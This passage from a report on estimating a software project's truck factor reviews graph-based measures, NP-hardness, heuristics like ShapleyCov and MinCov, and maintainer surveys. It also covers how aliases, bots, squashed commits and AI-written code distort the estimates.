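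Hypre's maintainers named 17 key developers but said that, in the worst case, the project could lose only three of them and continue successfully. Lisan and Norris compared the estimates with the 17, which made 12 the best estimate. But the maintainers' answer implies that losing a fourth developer would cause serious trouble, which makes the truck factor four. The estimate of 5 from plain commits was the closest to that.

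### Projects as graphs

Piccolo and colleagues separate the question of who knows what from the question of how much damage a departure does. They represent a project as a graph, a diagram with people on one side, tasks on the other, and a link wherever a person is able to do a task. In software the tasks are usually files, and one can use the DOA or any other rule to decide which links to draw. Two quantities then cover most of the older definitions:

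- The minimum critical set is the smallest group whose departure leaves more than half of the tasks with nobody.
- The maximum redundant set is the largest group that can leave without this happening.

Avelino's truck factor is the size of the minimum critical set. Under Zazworka's main definition, it is the number of people who can leave in the worst case while at least half of the tasks still have somebody. Piccolo and colleagues prove that this number is always one less than Avelino's, so for the same graph the two definitions differ only in whether they count the last departure. Any larger difference in results comes from how Zazworka and Avelino decide who knows each file or from shortcuts in the calculation.

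The maximum redundant set is a best case, because we choose who stays. Piccolo and colleagues show how misleading this can be with an example project of nine people and four tasks. One person, whom we'll call Iris, works on all four tasks. The other eight work on one task each, two per task. If Iris stays, the other eight can all leave and every task still has somebody, so the maximum redundant set has eight people. To leave three of the four tasks with nobody, Iris and six others must leave, so the minimum critical set has seven.

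Both numbers suggest a very safe project, but Iris is the only person who works on more than one task. If she leaves, the project splits into four pairs of people, and no pair shares work with another. Counts based on coverage don't reflect this split because they depend only on whether each task has at least one person, and every task would still have two.

Their alternative, which they call robustness, measures how well the tasks stay connected. Two tasks are connected if somebody works on both, or if a chain of people and tasks links them. The calculation removes people in the most damaging order and records the largest number of connected tasks after each departure. For a project with *n* people and *m* tasks:

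robustness = (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ) / (*m*(*n* − 1))

Here τ₁ is the largest number of connected tasks after one departure, τ₂ the number after two, and so on. The denominator is the total for a project of the same size in which everyone works on every task.

In the example, all four tasks are connected at first. When Iris leaves, the largest connected set drops to one task. It stays at one until the eighth departure and falls to zero at the ninth, so the total is 8. If all nine people worked on all four tasks, the value would be 4 after each of the first eight departures, for a total of 32. Robustness is therefore 8/32, or 0.25. Multiplying by nine people gives a truck factor of 2.25, where the older measures gave 8 and 7. (The paper also describes a smoother way to measure the same decline, which would give about 2.6.)

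This measure doesn't need a rule about how many files a project can lose, so it avoids the arbitrary cut-off of one half. It also reacts more sensibly to some changes in staffing. Piccolo and colleagues built artificial projects with 7,500 people and 10,000 tasks, then added newcomers who each worked on just one task. The minimum critical set kept growing with each addition, which implausibly suggests that a project could become indefinitely safer by hiring such people. Robustness as a share of the maximum fell, and the equivalent number of people stayed about the same.

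The case for robustness assumes that a project needs people who connect its parts. The correct answer of "between two and three" for the nine-person project is the researchers' own intuition, and they tested the measure on artificial graphs against expectations from management theory, not against projects that had lost people. The graph also doesn't show whether the tasks depend on each other. Suppose ten people are each the only author of one file. The minimum critical set is six, but robustness gives a truck factor of one. If the files are parts of one program, one is probably closer to the truth, because somebody has to make them work together. If they are plug-ins that run independently, the project loses only one plug-in when an author leaves, so a truck factor of one is far too pessimistic.

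### Why the exact answer is hard to find

It is easy to check whether a given group is critical by removing its members and counting the files that have nobody left. Finding the smallest such group is much harder because removing several people together may leave many files with nobody, even if removing any one of them would not. Zazworka's method tests every possible group, and each extra developer doubles the number of groups. With 21 developers there are about two million, and with 40 there are about a trillion. Ferreira and colleagues tried the method on 35 projects. It finished for the one with 21 contributors and was still running after three days for the other 34.

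Hannebauer and Gruhn showed in 2014 that the problem is NP-hard, and Piccolo and colleagues proved the same for the minimum critical set, the maximum redundant set and robustness. Nobody has found a method that solves every case of these problems quickly, and such a method would also quickly solve a large family of other difficult problems.

The proof that finding the minimum critical set is NP-hard uses a network of friends. Suppose each person is a developer and each friendship is a file whose only authors are those two people. A file is abandoned only if both leave. If four people leave, at most six files are abandoned, and the total reaches six only if all four are friends with each other. A method that always found the smallest critical set quickly could therefore also quickly find groups of mutual friends of a given size in any network, which is a classic NP-hard problem.

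An exact answer is still possible for a small library, because NP-hardness describes how the work grows in the worst case. The calculation only involves file authors. A library with 15 of them has 32,768 possible groups, all of which a laptop can test in moments.

Larger projects need a shortcut such as Avelino's busiest-first rule, which gave three instead of two in the earlier example with Dan, Eve, Finn and Gita. The error can be far greater. In a project of 100 people and ten files, six people might each be the only author of one file, while the other 94 are all joint authors of the remaining four. If the six sole authors leave, six files are abandoned, so the truck factor is six. But the rule removes the other 94 people first, because each has four files. This abandons only four files, so the rule must also remove two of the sole authors, which gives a truck factor of 96.

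Real projects are unlikely to look like this, since 94 people would rarely all pass the DOA thresholds for the same file. But the example shows that when many people know the same files, the number of files someone knows is a poor guide to the damage their departure would do.

### Faster approximations

*Fast and Accurate Heuristics for Bus-Factor Estimation* (Piccolo, 2025) tested other ways of ordering the removals on more than 1,000 artificial projects. Removing the busiest person first sometimes gave severely inflated truck factors. The new methods found smaller critical groups and still handled graphs with millions of people and tasks in minutes. *The Critical Set problem* (Piccolo and Tagarelli, 2026) studied the closely related problem of finding the *k* people whose departure would leave the most items with nobody. The truck factor is the smallest *k* for which such a departure leaves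 more than half of the files with nobody.

One of the two proposed methods, ShapleyCov, gives each file one point and divides it equally among the file's authors. A developer's score is the sum over all their files. It equals the average number of files for which the developer would be the last author to leave if everybody left in random order. In the earlier example, Dan and Eve share four files and get two points each, while Finn and Gita each have three files to themselves and get three points. Removing developers in order from the highest score down removes Finn and Gita and gives the correct truck factor of two. In the project of 100 people, each sole author gets one point and each of the 94 joint authors gets about 0.04, so the method again finds the right answer.

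The other method, MinCov, works backwards by deciding who should leave last:

1. Set aside the developer with the fewest files.
2. Stop counting those files for everybody else.
3. Repeat with the remaining developers until nobody is left.
4. Reverse the order, so that the developer set aside last is the first to leave.

This tends to put people who share files next to each other in the order, so that whole files lose their authors early. That helps in the project with Iris, because after she leaves, the other eight people have one task each, and both ShapleyCov and the busiest-first rule treat them as equals. With bad luck, those two methods remove one person from each pair before any task has lost both its people, and return eight. MinCov removes both members of a pair together and always finds the correct critical set of seven.

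Piccolo and Tagarelli compared the methods on twelve real networks, scoring each by the share of items left with nobody, averaged over every possible number of departures. Their methods scored much higher than removing the busiest contributors first when many people shared each item. On a network of film ratings, MinCov scored 0.618 and the busiest-first order scored 0.242. On a network of GitHub developers and repositories, where 69% of the repositories had only one contributor, the scores were 0.757 and 0.724. A better order of removal may therefore change little in projects where most files have a single author. Piccolo and Tagarelli have not yet tested their methods against records of abandoned projects.

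MinCov is not always the better of the two. With Dan, Eve, Finn and Gita, it sets aside Finn and Gita first because they have the fewest files, so they leave last and the truck factor comes out as three. In the 100-person project it returns 96, the same as the busiest-first rule. All three methods can overestimate the truck factor for a given list of authors but never underestimate it, so anyone with a project too large for an exact search can run all three and keep the smallest result.

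## How often do the estimates match what maintainers say?

A faster or more exact search for the smallest critical group helps little if the list of file authors is wrong. Maintainers can check both the list and the result because they know who does the work and have some idea of what would happen if those people left. Their answers are an imperfect standard, since they are usually giving opinions about something that hasn't happened yet, but outsiders are unlikely to know better.

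### The 2015 survey

Avelino and colleagues ran the first large test in the summer of 2015. Of the 133 GitHub projects they had analyzed, 114 accepted "issues", public posts that people use to report faults and suggest improvements. The researchers opened an issue in each of these projects to ask whether the people their algorithm had picked out were the main developers, and whether the project would be in trouble without them. They wrote "main developers" rather than "authors" because a pilot study had shown that programmers tend to take "author" to mean the person who created a file.

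Developers from 67 projects replied. In 37 of these projects only one person answered, while in others several members discussed the question. The researchers dropped five projects where none of the ten biggest contributors had replied, which left 62. Two researchers then classified the answers independently and compared their results.

| Question | Agree | Partly agree | Disagree | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
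| Are these the main developers? | 31 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| Would the project be in trouble without them? | 24 | 6 | 27 | 5 |

Excluding unclear answers, developers at least partly agreed with the algorithm's list of important people in 84% of projects. In 53% of projects, they at least partly agreed that losing these people would cause trouble. The algorithm was therefore much better at identifying important people than at predicting what would happen without them.

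Even 53% is a generous count, because Avelino and colleagues treated some answers from fairly unworried developers as full agreement. A developer of Grunt, a tool that automates routine programming tasks, said yes but thought the community could find a new maintainer. A Bitcoin developer thought losing either of two people would be serious but probably not fatal.

A "yes" to the second question also does not confirm the estimate. Suppose the algorithm identifies five people and the maintainers agree that losing all five would be a disaster. Losing just two of them might be as bad, which would make the truck factor two, but nobody asked about smaller groups. This problem disappears only when the algorithm identifies a single person.

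Some maintainers may also have judged estimates that differed from those in the final paper. The survey closed in August 2015, and the research group posted its improved treatment of shared files the following month.

### Why maintainers disagreed

Maintainers who rejected the names usually did so because the algorithm had picked people from the project's past. In six of the nine projects where developers disagreed with the results, they said somebody else was now responsible. The creator of Jade, a language for writing web page templates, had been away for some time, and another developer had become the main maintainer. A developer of Kivy, a library for building apps, thought the analysis favoured "capital (existing files)" over current activity.

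The algorithm and a maintainer disagreed about AndroidAnnotations, a tool for writing Android apps. The algorithm named two people, who had authored 41% and 26% of the files. The maintainer wanted to add two others, who had authored only 17% and 9% but had made many recent commits. One of the original two was no longer active. The disagreement probably arose because the degree-of-authorship measure gives a lot of credit for creating a file.

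Some developers suggested counting only the past year's commits. A developer of the Clojure programming language pointed out that even the original author has to approach old enough code with "essentially fresh eyes". On this view, a founder who has stopped contributing is a poor choice for the list even if nobody else has changed the files.

Disagreement about the second question had a different cause. Developers at 27 projects did not expect trouble, and at 21 of them, they said other people could take over. Two of these projects had already lost the one developer the algorithm named. Metrics, a Java library for monitoring programs, had lost its main author about a year earlier, and some problems went unsolved for a long time until another developer offered to maintain it. Homebrew-Cask, which installs Mac applications, had also lost its main author, but its developers reported no trouble.

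The Metrics case could support either side. The project survived, but its users had to wait for repairs, which many of them would call trouble. The maintainers also answered on pages their users could read, so they had some reason to sound reassuring. Avelino and colleagues accept that projects can recruit successors, but argue that the transition is riskier when the departure is sudden.

Developers raised two further objections to the calculation itself. It treats every file as equally important, although a project can do without some features more easily than others. It also counts files that nobody expects to change again, and losing the author of such a file may not matter much.

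### Three algorithms and 35 reference values

Ferreira and colleagues tested the algorithms by Avelino, Cosentino and Rigby on 35 projects, using the truck factor that each project's own maintainers gave as the correct value. Avelino's algorithm matched the maintainers' number exactly for 71% of the projects, Cosentino's for 69% and Rigby's for 34%.

As a baseline for these percentages, guessing a truck factor of one for every project would have been right 57% of the time, because maintainers gave that number for 20 of the 35 projects.

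| Reference value | Projects | Avelino exact | Cosentino exact | Guess of "one" exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| 2–5 | 13 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 or more | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 35 | 25 | 24 | 20 |

(One passage of the paper puts Avelino's total at 24. The table leaves out Rigby's method because the paper's breakdown by size does not add up to its total.)

Guessing one for every project easily beats Rigby's method and comes within five projects of Avelino's algorithm. Avelino's advantage comes entirely from the 15 projects with a reference value above one, and it got only a third of those exactly right. Most of its misses were small, though, and it was within one of the maintainers' number for at least three quarters of the projects. Its largest miss was on Symfony, a framework for building websites in PHP, whose maintainers gave a truck factor of 15.

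Unlike a guess that the truck factor is one, the algorithms also identify specific people. Ferreira and colleagues compared these people with the maintainers' lists using precision (the share of the people identified who were on the maintainers' list) and recall (the share of the maintainers' list that the algorithm found). The F1 score combines the two and equals 1 only if the lists are identical. Avelino's and Cosentino's algorithms both had a median F1 of 1, while Rigby's had 0.5. Avelino's algorithm identified the right people in all but two of the projects where it got the truck factor right.

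### Do the reference values favour Avelino's algorithm?

Most of the reference values come from the 2015 survey. Ferreira and colleagues read the replies from all 67 projects and could extract a truck factor and a list of names from 27 of them. Developers had agreed with Avelino's result in 20 cases and corrected it in seven. To get the other eight values, the researchers asked 27 more projects directly for their truck factor and the names of the developers it counts.

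This method could favour Avelino's algorithm because maintainers saw its estimates before answering. A maintainer who reads that the truck factor is one may agree because it seems plausible, but might have said two if asked without a suggestion. A truck factor of one accounts for 19 of the 27 values from the original survey but only one of the eight new values, that of the web framework Tornado. This difference could also arise because the new projects, which all had at least 100 contributors, really do depend less on one person.

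The selection of replies gave the algorithm a second advantage, because its failures were more likely than its successes to drop out of the test. Ferreira and colleagues could use a plain "yes" as a reference value that matched the algorithm's, but they had to discard a plain "no" because it did not reveal the correct number.

The eight new projects avoid both problems, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of how Avelino's algorithm did on them. It matched the reference value for Tornado but not for Symfony. The other six had reference values between two and five. The algorithm matched four projects in that range in total, and at least two of those, AndroidAnnotations and the networking library Netty, were from the original survey, assuming that the rerun gave the same numbers. The algorithm therefore matched at most three of the eight new projects. That is well below 71%, although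 eight is a small sample and most of these projects were in the range where the algorithm does badly anyway.

Ferreira and colleagues argue that their method does not imply a bias, because principal developers confirmed every value and seven values differ from Avelino's results. They also accepted an answer only when the leading contributors who replied agreed on it. This evidence shows that maintainers felt free to object, but not that they would have reached the same numbers on their own. Cosentino's tool provides better evidence for their side. Nobody had shown the maintainers its estimates, yet it matched almost as many reference values as Avelino's algorithm and did better on values between two and five. However, the two methods use the same commits, so they will often agree even when both are wrong.

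Some of the reference values may also measure something other than a truck factor. IPython's is five because a developer wanted to add one expert to the four people Avelino's algorithm had named, even though the project expected simply to hire replacements. Metrics has a value of one, although it had already continued after its main author left. D3, a library for drawing charts, also has a value of one, although a developer there declined to answer the "existential, speculative question". In such cases the value seems to be the number of main developers, which can be quite different from the number the project can't do without.

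The same doubt applies to the test of the one-half rule. Ferreira and colleagues varied the share of files that Avelino's algorithm allows a project to lose, from 10% to 100%, and found the most exact matches at 50%. But most of the maintainers had reacted to estimates calculated with the 50% threshold, which biased the test toward it.

This objection applies less to their test of Cosentino's measures of knowledge. Counting every change equally gave 24 exact matches, while crediting only the last person to change a file gave 18. For Rigby's method, raising the number of random groups of each size from 1,000 to 10,000 left the exact matches at 12.

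### What happens when maintainers give their own numbers?

Lisan and Norris asked four other scientific software projects the same questions they had asked Hypre's maintainers, and three replied. The table gives their answers and the truck factor those answers imply, calculated as for Hypre. The estimates again use Cosentino's rule with three measures of work.

| Project | Key developers | Implied truck factor | Estimate from commits | From changed lines | From changes in text |
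|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETSc (scientific computing) | 7 | 5 | no result | 28 | 32 |
| LAMMPS (molecular simulation) | 4 | no answer | no result | 23 | 24 |
| NWChem (chemistry) | 4 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 13 |

None of the estimates matches either of the maintainers' figures, and most are several times too high. PETSc and LAMMPS each have more than 200 contributors, which makes the rule's thresholds very low. The rule did better at ranking people. The developers of LAMMPS and NWChem supplied names, and those people were at the top of the lists that Lisan and Norris calculated from changed lines and text, but the cut-off also included far too many others.

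Estimates for company projects have also been far off. Jabrayilzade and colleagues collected engineers' own figures for 13 projects at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. Avelino's algorithm differed from those figures by an average of 5.80 people. The engineers sometimes disagreed about the larger projects, so part of the difference may come from errors in their figures.

Exact matches were common in the test where most maintainers saw an estimate first, but rare where they supplied a number themselves. The way of asking can't fully explain this difference, because the projects also differ in size and type, and Lisan and Norris did not test Avelino's algorithm. Still, the 71% figure probably overstates how reliable an estimate for a new project would be.

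### Adding reviews and meetings

JetBrains keeps its commits, code reviews and meeting records in one system, which allowed Jabrayilzade and colleagues to build an estimate from all three. They kept Avelino's procedure for removing people but changed the score for knowledge of a file:

- A review earns half as much credit as a commit.
- A meeting counts towards a commit if the person who made the commit attended it within a week of making it. Everyone present earns credit according to the time they spent there.
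- All credit fades and loses half of its value in about five months.

The fading of code knowledge roughly agrees with the survey, in which 76% of engineers thought that such knowledge decays. The median estimate was that half of it is lost in four months, although individual answers varied a lot.

The new method only reduced the average error from 5.80 people to 5.46. Engineers named the key people for eight projects, and in seven of them the two methods produced identical lists, mainly because there was little review data. About two thirds of the people on those lists were right, but the lists missed about three fifths of the people the engineers had named. In two of the 13 projects, Avelino's algorithm also picked someone who had made no commits for over a year and a half.

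This is a weak test of whether including reviews and meetings helps, since there was so little review data to add. It shows that a sensible formula can't make up for missing records. An outsider couldn't use the whole method on an open-source project because they would not have the meeting records.

### Estimating from conversations alone

*Measuring Software Resilience Using Socially Aware Truck Factor Estimation* (Butler, O'Keeffe and Dash, 2025) goes further and leaves out commits altogether. Its estimator, SNet, builds a network of the people in a GitHub project, linking two people when one reviews the other's proposed change, asks the other for a review, assigns the other a task or comments on something the other posted. SNet ignores automated accounts and weights every kind of interaction equally. It then scores people by how well connected they are, keeps those with a score above 0.75,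 and counts the top 55% of that group.

SNet's truck factor is the number of people at the centre of the project's conversations. SNet does not look at files or simulate departures, so this number will be close to the truck factor as usually defined only if those people are also the ones the project can't do without.

Butler and colleagues tested SNet on 34 of the 35 projects that Ferreira and colleagues had used. It had a median F1 of 0.8 for naming the right people, the best of the four methods they compared. Its weakness was naming too many people. In a quarter of the projects, fewer than 40% of those it named were on the maintainers' list. Butler and colleagues chose SNet's cut-offs to maximise its accuracy and don't describe testing them on a separate set of projects, so it may do worse on other projects.

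To score the number itself, they divided each error by the reference value and averaged the results. An estimate that is one too high therefore has an error of 1 when the reference value is 1, but only 0.09 when it is 11. The table shows Avelino's algorithm, SNet, a method that weighs files by importance, and a version of Avelino's algorithm that also credits people for taking part in discussions. The last column shows the error for guessing "one", calculated from the published reference values.

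| Reference value | Avelino | SNet | File importance | Avelino with discussions | Guess of "one" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 2–5 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.43 | about 0.6 |
| 6 or more | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 | about 0.9 |
| All | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

SNet was better than Avelino's algorithm for projects with a truck factor between two and five but worse overall. Avelino's algorithm was often wrong by one, while SNet made fewer but larger errors, typically in projects with too few recorded conversations to build a useful network. Butler and colleagues suggest switching to a conventional method for such projects.

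The guess of one has a slightly lower average error than all four methods, partly because it can never be wrong by more than 100%, while an overestimate can. The middle rows show that the methods do provide information about projects with several key people. They lose that advantage because they sometimes overestimate the number for projects that depend on one person, which is the worst mistake for anyone who wants a warning.

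Avelino's algorithm had been right about every such project in 2017. In the new test, its average error was 0.16 across 19 projects, or three people too many in total. The new test used the same answers from maintainers but different repository data. Nobody had saved copies of the repositories, so Butler and colleagues downloaded the histories again and cut them off at the estimated date of each survey. They had to drop Sass, a tool for writing web page styles, because its history no longer went back far enough. For the eight newer projects they assumed a date in January 2017, while Ferreira and colleagues had used commits up to September 2016. These changes in the data may have caused the new errors, and differences in how the researchers merged aliases may also have contributed.

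### Which files matter?

*BFSig* (2023) is the method in the table that weighs files by importance. Three of the researchers behind the JetBrains study developed it with two colleagues, and it addresses the 2015 complaint that the standard algorithm treats all files alike. BFSig works out which files depend on which others and gives more weight to the significant ones, so losing the only author of a central file counts for more than losing the author of a minor one.

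The later thesis on the method, *Leveraging file significance in bus factor estimation*, compares its estimates with figures from practitioners on five well-known GitHub repositories. Weighting the files reduced the average error by up to 18% compared with earlier methods. It also reduced the number of missed low truck factors by 18%. In the test by Butler and colleagues, the method did best of the four for projects with a truck factor of two or more but worst for those with a truck factor of one. The weights therefore seem to help with larger teams, but there is little sign yet that they help with projects that depend on a single person.

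Ferreira (2017), in *Concentration of Knowledge in Software Projects*, examined whether the people an algorithm named were the ones who knew the most complex parts of four Java projects. She similarly concluded that truck factor estimates should account for the importance of the code.

### People who know more than they commit

Weighting files and reviews does not help identify people who contribute mainly in other ways. One of the 15 people on Symfony's list was only its 22nd most active committer. When the project announced that he was joining its core team, it praised his ability to draw hundreds of comments on his proposals and engage the community. None of the three algorithms that Ferreira and colleagues tested could have detected this from the commits.

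According to Jabrayilzade and colleagues, Ferreira's group later found people like him in about a third of the projects with reference values. Developers told the group that these people contributed by reviewing code, writing tests and documentation, supporting tools and dealing with others in the community. Some of this work leaves commits, but far fewer than its value to the project would suggest. Pilone, Raglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Code Authorship in Large FLOSS Projects*, therefore distinguish between the concentration of authorship, which researchers can measure from commits, and the concentration of knowledge.

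Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, objects more generally that no tool can take account of "general knowledge". Someone may answer questions about a project for years without committing anything. Stenberg argues that commits are reasonable evidence that a person knows the code, but that a lack of them is not evidence of ignorance.

By 2017, Stenberg had made about 57% of curl's roughly 22,000 commits, so counting the fewest people who made half the commits would have given the project a truck factor of one. The next most active committer had made about 12% and was no longer involved. But the project had thanked nearly 1,600 people by name, about three times as many as had written a commit. Each release had around 40 contributors, about half of them new. Stenberg took this as a sign that many people understood the code and that the real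 truck factor was higher than a tool would calculate.

The objection is a sound point about evidence, but it doesn't show that curl's truck factor was high. Reporting a fault or answering users' questions takes much less knowledge than maintaining the whole program, and half of the contributors to a typical release were new. Stenberg also had to imagine the project without him, and he admitted he didn't know who would take over.

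## Which flaws in repository data distort the number?

Stenberg's objection was about knowledge that never reaches a repository. The commit history also contains errors that can lead an algorithm to credit the wrong person. Some make a project look safer than it is, and others make it look more fragile. A few can do either, depending on whether one counts commits or file authors.

### One developer under several names

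Git records whatever name and e-mail address a developer has set up on each computer, so the same person may commit as Jane Doe at work and jdoe at home. A program that does not merge these aliases counts them as two developers.

When the truck factor is calculated from commit counts, unmerged aliases can only raise it, because merging two names never increases the number of people needed to reach half of the commits. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* measured the effect on 189.9 million projects. One developer had made at least half of the commits in 90.15% of projects when every combination of name and address was treated as a separate person, and in 96.48% after merging. Of the 18.7 million projects that had appeared to need two or more people to reach half, 12 million needed only one after merging.

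Counting one person's aliases as separate people usually makes the truck factor from Avelino's algorithm too high. If two of Ana's aliases are both authors of a file, the algorithm has to remove her twice before the file counts as abandoned. But splitting a person can also make the truck factor too low by hiding an author. Suppose Ben created every file in a project and never changed any of them, and Ana then changed each file four times, twice from each of two addresses. Each of her aliases has a degree of authorship of 3.27, just below the minimum of 3.293, so Ben is the only author and the truck factor is one. Once the aliases are merged, Ana scores 3.95 and Ben 3.87, so both are authors of every file and the truck factor is two.

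Merging identities too freely causes the opposite error, making projects look more dependent on a single person than they are. Thousands of unrelated people have committed under placeholders such as "Your Name", and a rule that links everyone who shares a name or address joined about three million identities into one. The World of Code map avoids this giant cluster but still makes both kinds of error. In a test against pairs of names that people had rated by hand, 88% of its matches were correct, and it found 70% of the true matches.

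Aliases also produce false departures. When a developer changes e-mail address, it looks as if one person has left and another has taken over. In the World of Code, 28% of the apparent handovers between successive authors of a file were between two aliases of the same person.

### Bots

Automated accounts look like very productive developers. The busiest account in the World of Code collection is Dependabot, which updates the outside libraries that projects use. It has made 114.7 million commits in 5.3 million projects. Bots are about 0.5% of the identities in the collection but make 5% of the commits.

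Bots can raise or lower a commit-based count. In the earlier example with 60 commits by Ana, 25 by Ben and 15 by Cy, the 50% count is one. If a bot adds 50 commits, Ana no longer has half the total and the count rises to two. If the bot adds 100, it reaches half by itself and the count falls back to one, with the bot counted as the developer the project can't lose.

Avelino's algorithm is less affected by Dependabot, which mostly edits lists of required libraries rather than source code. A bot that reformats source files causes more distortion, because each of its commits counts as a change by another developer and lowers the scores of the people who wrote the file.

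### Plug-ins, copied code and generated code

Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs, shows how much the choice of files can matter. Its repository contained thousands of recipes, each with instructions for installing one program. Most recipes came from the users or developers of those programs, and few came from Homebrew's core developers. Avelino and colleagues got a truck factor of 250 with the recipes included, but most of those 250 people knew only the recipes they had contributed. Without the recipes, the truck factor was 2, so losing two people would have left most of the core without an author.

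The same exclusion reduced Homebrew-Cask's truck factor from 56 to 1, and excluding drivers reduced Linux's from 130 to 57. Avelino and colleagues admit that the line between core and optional files is less clear in other projects, at least to outsiders. Including plug-ins can also lower the estimate. If the founder wrote most of them, counting them credits the founder with more files and can lower the truck factor to one, even if several people share the core.

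A large total can also hide how little the contributors' work overlaps. Pilone and colleagues used lines of code to calculate the 50% count for each folder in 80 large open-source projects. In most of the long-lived projects, over 80% of folders had a single contributor who wrote most of the lines in that folder.

Copied third-party code usually lowers the estimate. Suppose five people have each written eight of a project's 40 files. Three of them have to leave before more than half of the files are abandoned. If Ana then copies in an outside library of 50 files, she becomes the apparent author of 58 files out of 90, and the truck factor drops from three to one even though nobody's knowledge has changed. Such copying is common. Avelino and colleagues cite a 2014 survey in which nearly two thirds of senior IT professionals had Java applications with half of their code from elsewhere.

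Conventional code generators, which turn a short specification into many files, have the same effect because the person who ran the generator gets credit for the files. In 2015, some maintainers rejected the algorithm's list of main developers because of automatically generated files.

### Lost history

Many projects began on older version control systems and later moved to Git. If the move did not preserve the history, whoever uploaded the files appears to have created them all, and earlier contributors are missing from the record. This normally lowers the truck factor. Avelino and colleagues excluded only projects that had received more than half of their files this way, so a project that received 40% of its files in one upload would pass their test.

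Renaming files can cause a similar distortion on a smaller scale. Git may treat a file that somebody has moved and heavily rewritten as a new one. Whoever moved it then gets the creator's bonus, which counts as much as almost seven ordinary changes. When somebody splits a file, the new file's history likewise starts with the person who split it. Git's rename detection solves only part of the problem, and Avelino and colleagues did not measure how much copying and splitting affect their results.

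### Squashed commits

On GitHub, a contributor usually proposes a change as a pull request, which may contain many commits. A maintainer who accepts it can keep those commits or "squash" them into one. *The Ground Is Shifting* (Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu, 2026) describes how squashing may reduce three weeks of work, twenty commits and suggestions from several reviewers to one change by one author on one date.

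The share of public projects with more than 1,000 commits that used squashing rose from 18% in 2016 to 39% in 2025. Bock and colleagues also examined eight widely used projects that squash at least some of their pull requests, including Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for running AI models. In these projects, between 35% and 65% of accepted pull requests had more than one commit. These figures don't show how often a developer loses all credit, because many pull requests with several commits have only one author, and a project counts as using squashing even if it did so only once.

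Squashing tends to lower the estimate from Avelino's algorithm. If Ana created a file and changed it twice, Ben becomes a joint author with his third change. But if he makes ten commits in one pull request and a maintainer squashes them, the algorithm counts only one change, and Ana remains the sole author. A second person who worked on the same pull request may not be counted at all. The commit message sometimes lists that person as a co-author, but a program that reads only the author field will not include them.

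Squashing can have the opposite effect on a 50% count based on commits. Suppose Ana makes five pull requests of twelve commits each, and 40 outsiders make one commit each. With the full history, Ana has 60 of 100 commits and the 50% count is one. If each pull request is squashed into one commit, she has 5 of 45 and the count rises to 19, although her share of the work is the same.

### Founders who have left

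The degree of authorship ignores dates, so a founder who left years ago can still count as the author of many files. According to Avelino and colleagues, this often happens when one person writes most of the code and later becomes a project leader or mentor. The group the algorithm identifies may then include people who have already left.

This can make a project look safer than it is. In this report's first example, Ana understood four of ten files and Ben and Chloe three each, which gave a truck factor of two. If Ana left three years ago and nobody has learned her files, losing either Ben or Chloe would now leave seven files that nobody understands.

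It can also make a project look worse than it is. Suppose Ana wrote six of the ten files and has left, but Ben and Chloe now look after them and have needed to change each only once or twice. The algorithm gives a truck factor of one, with Ana as the one developer counted. Because she has left, the project is already in serious trouble by the algorithm's rule, even though Ben and Chloe are maintaining it without difficulty.

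One remedy is to count only recent work, such as the past year's commits, which usually lowers the estimate. Pilone and colleagues summarise a study by Orrei and colleagues, who compared several versions of the 50% count on 1,011 popular projects. When they counted all changed lines, 99.5% of the projects scored below 12; when they gave older lines less weight, 99.3% scored below 7. The average also fell when they left out people who had not contributed in the past year.

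A lower number is not necessarily more accurate. Evidence that people forget code within months supports using a recent window, as do maintainers' complaints about outdated names. But a window also excludes a developer who wrote a stable file two years ago and still answers questions about it. In a small library with few commits, one busy month can make a temporary contributor look indispensable. Avelino and colleagues suggest looking only at recently changed files in projects where many files are stable, since the people who wrote the stable files may never be needed again. Another compromise is to assign authors from the full history, treat anyone inactive for a year as already gone, and find the smallest number of further departures that would leave more than half of the files with no remaining author. In the first example, this gives the correct answer of one.

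### Code written by AI agents

The flaws so far concern who wrote the code. AI coding agents add another problem, because the person recorded as the author may never have worked out how the code functions. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of coding agents in 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that between 22% and 29% had adopted them by February 2026.

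An agent that signs its work usually adds itself as a co-author in the commit message and leaves the human user as the main author, so a truck factor program credits the human with everything the agent wrote. Less often, the agent is listed as the author. Users can turn off both kinds of signature.

*Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unsigned agent commits can be found and corrected for. The team collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established projects. Agents had signed about 6% of the commits made between June 2025 and August 2026, which is a lower bound on their real share. The team then hid the signatures and trained programs to recognise agents' work. When agent commits made up a realistic share of the total, only a third of the commits that the best program flagged had an agent's signature. Some of the rest may have been unsigned agent work, but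 nobody could tell which. Most of the signal came from long commit messages and large changes rather than the code itself, so a developer can remove much of it by editing the message.

Git's author field can credit people with code that language models wrote. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes an extreme case, a project in which models wrote a proof in a form that a computer can check. The models generated all 2,778 commits, yet Git credits 83% of them to human accounts, and 72% have no mark of an agent. A truck factor for this repository would mostly count people who wrote none of its code. They may understand the mathematics well, but the commits are not evidence of it.

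Developers could learn an agent's code afterwards by reviewing or repairing it, but the evidence on how often they do so is mixed. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 agent-written pull requests that projects had accepted, mostly in the first half of 2025. When such a change needed a fix within 30 days, the same agent supplied it in 70% of cases and a human in 27%. They also cite Duma and colleagues, who found that 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. But they cite Sawada and colleagues too, who tracked 508 agent-generated files and found that humans made 83% of the commits. These results can all be true, since fixes are only a small part of later work on a file. A missing review record also doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because the developer directing the agent may have checked it before submitting.

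### A simulation of copied AI code

Cury and Avelino tried to estimate how much generated code could change a truck factor. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, they searched GitHub in November 2024 for source files containing links to shared ChatGPT conversations. After removing broken links and conversations without code, they had 2,094 files. They compared the code in each conversation with the lines the developer added in the same commit, and counted only exact matches as copied. Among the cases with a meaningful match, the average share of copied code was 39%.

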